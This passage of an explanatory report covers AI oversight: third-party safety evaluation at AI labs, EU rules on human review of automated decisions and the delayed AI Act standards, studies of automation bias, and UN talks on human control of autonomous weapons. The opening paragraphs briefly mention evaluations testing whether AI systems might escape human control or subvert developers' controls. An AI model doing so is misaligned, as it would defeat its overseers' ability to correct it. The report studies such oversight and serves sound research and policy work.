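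Many safety researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Chief executive Sam Altman had spoken of employee-level access, which Transluce says it does not have. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism but welcomes the program because the assessors are credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them. The program is a pilot, which Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow with a broader assessment in early 2027.

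The most serious restriction is probably that Transluce cannot publish its results about internal-only models, at least one of which it will examine. Apollo had argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise before release. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which might act on it.

Some researchers doubt that an evaluator's verdict is enough, even when the evaluator has full access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't check a company against a standard as an accountant would. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't challenge the evaluator's judgment or work out better standards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*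 (2026) offers a partial solution, in which developers would make specific safety claims and evaluators would try to verify or disprove them and publish the results. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this model. One of the claims it tests is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls.

Anthropic's reason for secrecy still has some force. Publishing evidence about faster AI research could worsen the risk that METR was assessing if it helped other companies speed up their own research. But this is a better reason to hide a training method than to hide how often a company's monitoring failed, and Anthropic itself decides which kind of information its redactions cover. By contrast, when Dun & Bradstreet claimed that its credit model was a trade secret, the EU Court of Justice left it to a regulator or a judge to decide what could stay secret.

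## Human oversight and the European Union's technical standards, 2018 to 2026

CK, the Austrian customer whom a phone company turned down after an automated credit check, won a right to an explanation. Many people in that position would also want a human to review their case. EU law has offered some protection of this kind since 2018, first in the GDPR and then in the AI Act, but neither law specifies how careful the review has to be. The EU has left much of that question to private standards bodies, whose work is so late that it helped delay part of the AI Act.

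### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can generally demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

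The word "solely" offers an obvious way around the rule. If a bank has an employee click "confirm" on each of its software's refusals, it can argue that a person made the decision. If that argument succeeded, the applicant would lose Article 22's protections. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they finalized in February 2018, three months before the GDPR took effect. They wrote that a company can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement," and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam court applied much the same idea when it found that the role of Uber's staff was little more than symbolic.

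In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a SCHUFA credit score could itself be an automated decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them.

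The Court divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. Nobody disputed that software alone had produced the score. Whether the score counted as a decision with significant effects depended on how lenders used it, and the German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

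The Court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could decline to explain the logic of the score to OQ because it had decided nothing. The lender would have to explain it but generally wouldn't have the information. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so a score that counts as a decision under the article is illegal unless one of the exceptions covers it.

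So the Court looked at how far the score determined the outcome, not how carefully anyone at the bank had considered it. A token reviewer doesn't help a company much under that test. But a commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the conclusion depended on the German court's factual finding about refusals. The test might or might not cover a lender that turned down 70 percent of people with low scores. The rate of agreement is also an imperfect sign of how carefully a person reviewed each case, since a clerk who studies every file and usually finds the score right will agree with it about as often as one who never opens a file.

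### What Article 14 requires

The GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement. Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to ensure that the people who are involved in a decision can affect the outcome. It covers high-risk systems, including many that employers, lenders and welfare offices use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs.

The first requires developers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use." The developer can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the organization using it to carry out, or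 both.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable an overseer to do:

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | How much technical knowledge this takes |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Whether awareness is enough if the person relies on the output anyway |
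| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | What this means when even the developer can't fully explain the output |
| (d) | Decide "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse the output | How much time the person needs to form an independent view |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar | Who may stop it, and on what evidence |

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the whole list. A developer can therefore argue that a particular clause matters less for its product.

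The fifth paragraph is the only one that sets a number. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do some of the worst damage.

The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." It doesn't mention time, and it also leaves the organizations free to organize their own resources when they carry out the developer's oversight measures.

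### A caseworker with 200 files

Suppose a welfare office uses software to flag benefit claims for possible fraud, and one caseworker reviews 200 flagged files a day before the office suspends any payments. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the caseworker has 2.4 minutes per file. Suppose also that a thorough review takes 15 minutes and that 10 of the 200 flags are wrong.

A lawyer for the claimants could argue that the words "in any particular situation" require the caseworker to be able to reach an independent view of every file. That would take 50 hours of work a day, so the office would need seven caseworkers instead of one. The office manager could reply that staffing is for the office to decide, and that a two-minute look at each file is proportionate because claimants can appeal.

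A statistician might prefer to have the caseworker thoroughly review 32 files chosen at random, which is all that fits into a day. On average these would include only 1.6 of the 10 wrong flags, but the office would learn how often its software makes mistakes. However, software alone would then decide the other 168 cases, which the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies. An engineer might suggest that the caseworker watch the overall figures and halt the system if the number of flags jumps. That fits the clauses on monitoring and stopping, but the caseworker would not review any individual claims.

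One caseworker can't do all of this, and each proposal has some support in the text. If nobody settles the matter, the office will probably choose the two-minute look, because it takes little staff time and produces a record that a person approved every suspension. Some companies do even less. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies that need to document who oversees their AI systems often point to an organizational chart and assume that this is enough.

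Regulators could also check the office in very different ways. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 position paper, describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, an inspector would confirm that the caseworker had training and a button for rejecting flags. The office could easily pass that check but fail an experiment in which the inspector added files with known errors to the pile and counted how many the caseworker caught.

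### How well people catch a system's mistakes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies from around the world and concluded that most people can't do what the policies expect of them. He also thought the policies did harm, because the promise of a human reviewer made it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools and to blame front-line staff when something went wrong.

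An earlier example comes from Poland, where job centers began using software in 2014 that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. They may have made few changes because the software was usually right, but Panoptykon also reported that they were short of time and worried about repercussions from their supervisors. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

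Experiments can separate these explanations because the researchers know when the advice is wrong or biased. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one with about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, and published the results in 2025. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This result casts doubt on the AI Act's reliance on people like these to protect fundamental rights.

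Kyra Wilson and colleagues found a similar pattern in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one race, participants favored it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. The participants were online volunteers with little at stake, and a real recruiter might be more careful because of experience or less careful because of having hundreds of applications to read.

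Training is a natural remedy, and the AI Act requires it, but a 2025 trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi suggests that it has limits. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73 percent, and the others averaged 85 percent. Since only half their cases contained bad advice, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the overall 12-point gap. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without solving the problem.

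Overseers may also lose the skill they need. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so another change, such as in the doctors' workload, may explain the drop. If the effect is real, a person who was competent to oversee a system when a hospital bought it might not be a few years later.

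A person who overrides more often isn't necessarily a better overseer. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 review. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI was better. An override is therefore most useful when the overseer has information that the system lacks, for example that a claimant's income jumped because of a clerical error. As AI systems improve, unaided people will probably outperform them on fewer tasks, though people may still have a right to have a person consider their case.

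### Making review work

Many researchers think that better design would help. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried interfaces that made people think before they accepted AI advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. People relied less on wrong advice with these interfaces than when the software only showed an explanation with its advice. They also disliked the interfaces that helped them most, which might discourage companies from selling such designs.

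Other design choices can make human oversight worse. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people a data-labeling task with AI suggestions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong became less engaged and accepted more of the wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. A welfare office that requires a written justification for rejecting a flag but not for accepting one may create the same incentive.

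The best evidence that human review can work with AI comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this arrangement or to one in which AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones. In results published in 2025, the AI arrangement found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading. The final results, published in 2026, covered cancers found between screenings, which are often ones the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers designed the trial to show that the AI arrangement was no worse, so this difference isn't strong evidence that it was better.

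Radiologists have advantages that most overseers lack. They are specialists, they look at the original image as well as the score, and they often find out later whether a patient had cancer. The welfare caseworker, by contrast, may never learn which suspended claimants were honest.

Random checks could supply some of that feedback. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. If the welfare office added 10 files with known errors each day, it could measure how many the caseworker caught. This would take about 5 percent of the caseworker's time. Staff may learn to recognize the test files, and the errors that managers invent may not resemble the software's real ones. But the checks would give "effectively overseen" a meaning that an inspector could check.

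Green proposed shifting the burden from the caseworker to the institution. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and present evidence that its plan for human oversight works, before the public or its representatives decided whether to approve it. Such a review would have been useful in Poland before 2014. But the requirement would also delay the adoption of useful tools, and an agency could satisfy it with a weak study unless someone independent checked the evidence.

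The AI Act leaves the choice between these approaches open. Legislators wrote the goal into Article 14 and expected European standards to supply most of the detail.

### How a standard becomes part of the law

The EU has worked this way since 1985, mostly for products such as toys and machinery. Legislators set "essential requirements," for example that a machine must not injure its operator, and engineers work out the details, such as how thick a guard has to be. In February 2026, the European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

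The Commission first sends a formal request to the European standards bodies. For the AI Act these are CEN and CENELEC, private organizations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which has existed since June 2021, drafts the text. The draft then goes out for public comment, and the national bodies normally vote on the final version. If the Commission finds that the standard meets the law's requirements, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act.

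Developers don't have to use a harmonised standard, but they have a strong incentive to. A developer that chooses its own method has to persuade a regulator that its system can be "effectively overseen." If it follows the standard instead, the regulator has to show that the system can't be.

The Commission and the standards bodies have also agreed on a checklist for judging drafts, which makes it hard to write a good standard on human oversight. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should avoid interpreting the law. Turning "effectively overseen" into a reproducible test seems to require interpreting the law.

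Under the checklist, requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The Commission's request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, but not Article 26, which deals with the organizations that use the systems. A harmonised standard might therefore specify the caseworker's screen and stop button, but it probably won't limit how many files the caseworker handles per day. The office sets that number until a regulator or a court objects.

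### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, accuses the EU in *Bias baked in* (2025) of letting technology companies write the rules for their own products. The group counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55 percent came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society groups, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025).

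The Commission told the Ombudsman nearly the opposite, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be roughly right. Some independents may be consultants with corporate clients, whom Corporate Europe Observatory would have counted as industry, and some experts may not have answered the questionnaire. But outsiders can't check, because the committee's membership list is on a private platform and gives only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission says it doesn't hold official statistics either.

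The EU funds four organizations to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. Some have real influence over the drafting. The small-business group leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and the consumer group has experts in every working group. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents workers, receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, including those unrelated to AI.

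These groups can argue for changes, but the national bodies have the votes. In a presentation to standards officials, ETUC (2026) complained that only "professional" standardizers could afford to take part, and that it didn't have the 34 experts it would need to send one to each national body. It said its right to give a formal opinion was nice to have but had "limited teeth."

Corporate Europe Observatory's deeper complaint is about what the committee decides. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), its summary of the report, argues that harmonised standards had previously covered technical matters such as chemicals in toys, and that the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights, transparency and fairness. Engineers can measure how much force a machine guard withstands, but no measurement can settle how many honest claimants a welfare office should be allowed to wrongly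 cut off, because that depends on how people weigh the harm to claimants against the cost of more staff. Deciding what counts as sufficiently representative data under Article 10 involves similar choices.

The Commission says in its defense that industry has the necessary expertise and will be the main user of the standards, and that the Commission supervises the work closely. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote, and in February 2025 it reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. It can refuse to cite a finished standard. The European Parliament and national governments can object even after the Commission has cited a standard, and the Commission can then withdraw it.

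The Commission has already used this supervision to reject an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management. Adopting it could have saved JTC 21 time, but the standard mainly covers risks to an organization's own objectives, while the Act addresses the risk of harm to other people. Companies could have followed the standard conscientiously and still overlooked the people the Act is supposed to protect.

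But the Commission can check a draft only against the law, and Article 14 is too open to rule out much. A standard that required a stop button and a training manual might pass, and so might one that required developers to show that overseers catch most planted errors. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal conditions. So Corporate Europe Observatory is right that the committee has value choices to make, though it hasn't shown that companies have used their numbers on the committee to make bad ones. Sunstein's condition for leaving decisions to others was that lawmakers have no special reason to fear bias in the people deciding. Lawmakers seem to have a fairly good reason here, because many of the committee's members work for the companies it helps to regulate.

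More openness would make that fear easier to test. The committee's minutes are not public, and its code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for. In a reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) cited data protection and copyright, and suggested interested people join through their national standards body. It later told the Ombudsman that draft standards are not yet part of EU law, so the court ruling that gave the public access to finished standards doesn't cover them. It also said that applying its usual conflict-of-interest rules would exclude companies that develop AI and much of the expertise.

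In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the courts had not decided whether the public has a right to see minutes and lists of participants. On November 27, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to make the process more open. People can already comment on drafts during the public consultation, but by then the committee has settled most of the content, and readers can't tell who argued for it.

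### Missed deadlines

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and the Commission issued an updated request in June 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has kept up to date, gives the new deadline as August 2025, while a paper from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. The standards bodies missed both dates.

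In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. One let them publish a standard after a successful public consultation, without the usual final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that the draft on quality management was out for consultation and that one on risk management would follow soon.

The quality management standard came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. It covers the procedures a developer must have under Article 17, such as keeping records and assigning responsibilities, but it doesn't specify what makes an overseer effective. Article 14 still has no finished standard, more than three years after the Commission asked for one.

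### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The amendment to the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026. The rules for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare now apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

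The amendment gives the late standards as one reason for the delay, and there is good evidence that this wasn't just an excuse. In June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready. The Commission's original proposal also tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained. The Commission would have had little reason to include that link if it had simply wanted to please industry.

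Meanwhile, in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause or grace period, but four months later the Commission proposed a pause. Over those four months, the standards had fallen further behind, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had also called for a pause in the high-risk rules. His 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness had strongly influenced the Commission.

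The companies had also asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, but those rules took effect in August 2025 as planned. The Commission hadn't requested harmonised standards for them, but developers had a code of practice to follow instead. This suggests that the lack of practical instructions mattered a good deal, because similar lobbying failed where a substitute was available.

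Still, the missing standards didn't force anyone to postpone the rules. The Act allows developers to comply without standards, and it lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write them and might issue guidance instead. It was therefore choosing to wait, and pressure from business probably made that choice easier. European banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, was disappointed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she notes that officials spoke of simplification and competitiveness, but argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time.

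Slow progress on the standards was probably the main reason a delay seemed justified, and lobbying probably helped bring about the decision to delay. It's harder to say whether companies also slowed down the standards. Many of the experts in JTC 21 work for businesses that benefited from the delay, but there is no good public evidence that they slowed the work. The committee had plenty of other reasons to be slow, since it worked by consensus on a new subject under an unclear law. Its minutes might show whether companies played a part, but they aren't public.

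In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the whole standards system that would make it faster and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The changes may come too late for the AI Act. Parliament and the national governments replaced the link between the high-risk rules and the standards with fixed dates, so the developer of the welfare office's software will have to comply with Article 14 in December 2027 even if JTC 21 hasn't finished the standards.

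## Human control over weapons: the talks from 2013 to 2026

The AI Act exempts systems that are only for military use, so its rules on human oversight don't cover weapons. Governments have discussed control over weapons separately, at United Nations meetings in Geneva that began in 2014. Most agree that people should keep some control over the use of force, but after twelve years they still disagree about how much and whether a treaty should require it.

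### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36 is a small British organization that works to limit the harm weapons cause. In April 2013 it published a paper on British policy toward autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The paper called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks."

Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff later explained the phrase with two premises. The first is that nearly everyone finds it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer recommends it, without understanding the situation, doesn't really have control. The word "meaningful" excludes that case, but it doesn't specify what a better-informed person would have to know or do. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because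 it wanted a general principle that did not depend on context.

Several governments used the phrase "meaningful human control" at the first Geneva meeting, and it soon became the usual way to frame the subject. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof suggested in 2016 that its imprecision was part of its appeal. Some supporters feared that machines would mistake civilians for soldiers. Others wanted to hold someone responsible for an unlawful attack, and still others believed that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it was.

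These reasons may lead to different conclusions. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, who get frightened and angry. If he is right, people who want human control only to prevent mistakes would have a reason to give it up, but people who object to machines killing people would not.

### The American formula

The Pentagon had chosen its own wording a few months before Article 36 did. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

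"Control" suggests that a person can affect what a weapon does, while a commander can exercise "judgment" once, in deciding to launch it, and have no influence afterward. "Appropriate" also lets the required level of judgment vary with the weapon and the situation, and for some weapons it could be very low.

The United States told the Geneva talks in 2018 that focusing on control could obscure the real issue, which was whether a weapon does what its commander intends. This is a reasonable point. A crew firing unguided rockets approves every launch but may have little idea where the rockets will land, whereas a missile that corrects its own course is more likely to hit the intended target.

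The American phrase still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if something failed. The military would also have to keep records of how the weapon selected its targets. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, which may help explain why Republicans accepted language that Democrats had drafted.

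### One gun and several answers

Governments and scholars have proposed several definitions of human control. Some would require a person to approve each attack, or at least be able to abort it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has recommended limits on the types of targets an autonomous weapon may attack, the area it may cover and how long it may operate. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that a system should respond to the reasons that matter to the people using it, and that at least one person should understand it well enough to take responsibility.

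The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies have used since 1980 to protect ships from incoming missiles, shows how far apart these proposals are. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at fast objects approaching the ship without anyone approving the shot.

Suppose a missile flying at 300 meters per second appears 6 kilometers away, and the gun has a range of 1.5 kilometers. The crew has 15 seconds before the gun needs to fire. If the missile is three times as fast, the crew has 5 seconds. Several missiles may also arrive together.

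| Requirement | Does the gun meet it in automatic mode? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | No | The gun fires without further approval |
| A person can abort an attack | On paper | The crew can switch it off but may have only seconds to notice a mistake |
| Limits on targets, area and duration | Probably | It fires only at fast approaching objects near the ship, and the crew can limit how long it stays on |
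| It responds to its users' reasons, and someone takes responsibility | Partly | A captain can take responsibility, but the gun reacts to speed and course, not to whether an aircraft is friendly |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Yes, on the American view | The captain judged when to switch it on |

A rule that required a person to approve each attack would leave sailors less able to defend themselves, and few governments would accept it for the Phalanx. Human approval doesn't guarantee safety either. In 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American plane that was towing a practice target, after a gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the plane was out of the way. The two crew members ejected and survived.

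Limits on area and duration matter more for a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy searches for radar signals for hours and dives into the source. Its operators know what kind of object it will hit, but not which one, and they can't be sure that a school bus won't be parked next to the radar after launch. Article 36 (2024) traces the legal and ethical problems of autonomous weapons to the fact that the user doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

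### Ten years of drafting

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. They set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons, which first met in 2017.

In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines." Another calls for human-machine interaction that "may take various forms" at different stages of a weapon's life. None requires a person to control an attack. Russia, the United States and supporters of a ban could all accept this wording because it let each keep its existing policy.

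The experts then worked on a more detailed draft under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. The July 2024 version called for "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement." By November, "control" had replaced "involvement," and the draft prohibited the use of weapons that operated without such control and judgment, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The new wording combined Article 36's noun, "control," with "context-appropriate," the kind of adjective that Article 36 had wanted to avoid.

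The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 18, 2025) is weaker on this point. In it, human judgment and control is "needed" to ensure that weapons comply with international law, and states "should" ensure such control, but the list of prohibitions no longer mentions it. The chair also moved the phrase out of the part about existing legal obligations, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The move matters because governments disagree about whether the laws of war already require human control or only require certain results, such as sparing civilians.

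The draft does describe how states should keep control:

- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects
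- have a person assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command

The experts had mostly chosen to set limits on the weapon rather than require approval of each attack. The "and/or" also made an abort button optional, since a drone that destroys itself after two hours would be enough. The Phalanx would count as an autonomous weapon under the draft's definition, though the draft allows some types to be excluded later.

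An earlier version had asked states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable," but the December draft required only that people could adequately anticipate and control the effects. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for the earlier wording to be restored. It was back by August, and the ICRC (2026) welcomed it as a way to apply the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The United States and Russia had it removed in September. An explainability requirement could have been a serious obstacle for targeting software that uses machine learning, because even its developers often can't explain a particular output.

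### The last night in September

The experts' final session ended in the early hours of September 5, 2026. The report they adopted still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists several other losses. The text no longer covers the design and development of weapons or mentions ethical considerations. Instead of all international law, it now refers only to the laws of war, which mostly don't cover police use of autonomous weapons.

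The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats also removed a requirement that people review targets selected by AI (IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarizes the article). Another summary, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, where smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. In June, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, but the administration had not published a new version by late September. The 2023 version contained provisions similar to some of those that American diplomats were deleting in Geneva.

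### What each side wants

Russia and the United States oppose a new treaty and argue that existing law is enough, according to ThePrint. The laws of war already prohibit attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. Russia accepts that people should control weapons but says that each state should decide how. On that view, an international text could mention human control if it left the definition to each state.

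Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules place obligations on people and states, not on machines. If a drone misidentifies an ambulance, the commander who launched it may not have intended or foreseen the attack, and a court might be unable to convict anyone. The state could still be responsible under international law, so the gap in accountability is smaller than campaigners sometimes suggest. But holding the state responsible afterwards does little to prevent such an attack, while limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate could make one less likely.

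The supporters also disagree among themselves. Article 36 wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft does not do, but its *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* welcomed a joint statement that the draft was ready for negotiation. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. China has said it favors a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but in 2018 it defined them as weapons that nobody can stop once launched and that learn by themselves, a definition that hardly any existing weapon would meet.

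At the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, resolutions on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4 in 2023, 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. The United States supported the first two and opposed the last. These majorities show that most governments want to keep discussing the subject, but the resolutions didn't require them to accept a particular meaning of human control.

Voluntary summits on military AI have lost support as their texts have become more practical. More than 60 countries signed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its "Pathways to Action," which tried to put the earlier ideas into practice. The drop would fit a pattern in which specific commitments drive signatories away, but relations between the major powers had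 also worsened and the United States had a new government, so the wording may not explain all of it.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on new rules. Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter for the advocacy group Lex International, followed the drafting almost hour by hour. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that most members initially backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.

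By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate," and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments." The term "framework protocol" appeared on Friday afternoon, though nobody seemed to know what it meant. Later drafts included an instrument with "binding and non-binding" elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions," and both were gone by 3:30.

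The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. This wording is strategically ambiguous about the goal of the talks, so governments that want a treaty can still work toward one, and Russia can say it never agreed to negotiate one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Activists complained that the decision merely postponed the problem for two years.

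The vague wording kept Russia and the United States in the talks, but both can still veto whatever the group produces. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to negotiate them elsewhere. A group of governments did this in 1997, when they agreed to ban antipersonnel landmines after the same convention had failed to do so. That treaty led to the destruction of tens of millions of mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But a treaty with specific rules can also lose members when circumstances change. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

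### Biden and Xi agree on one decision

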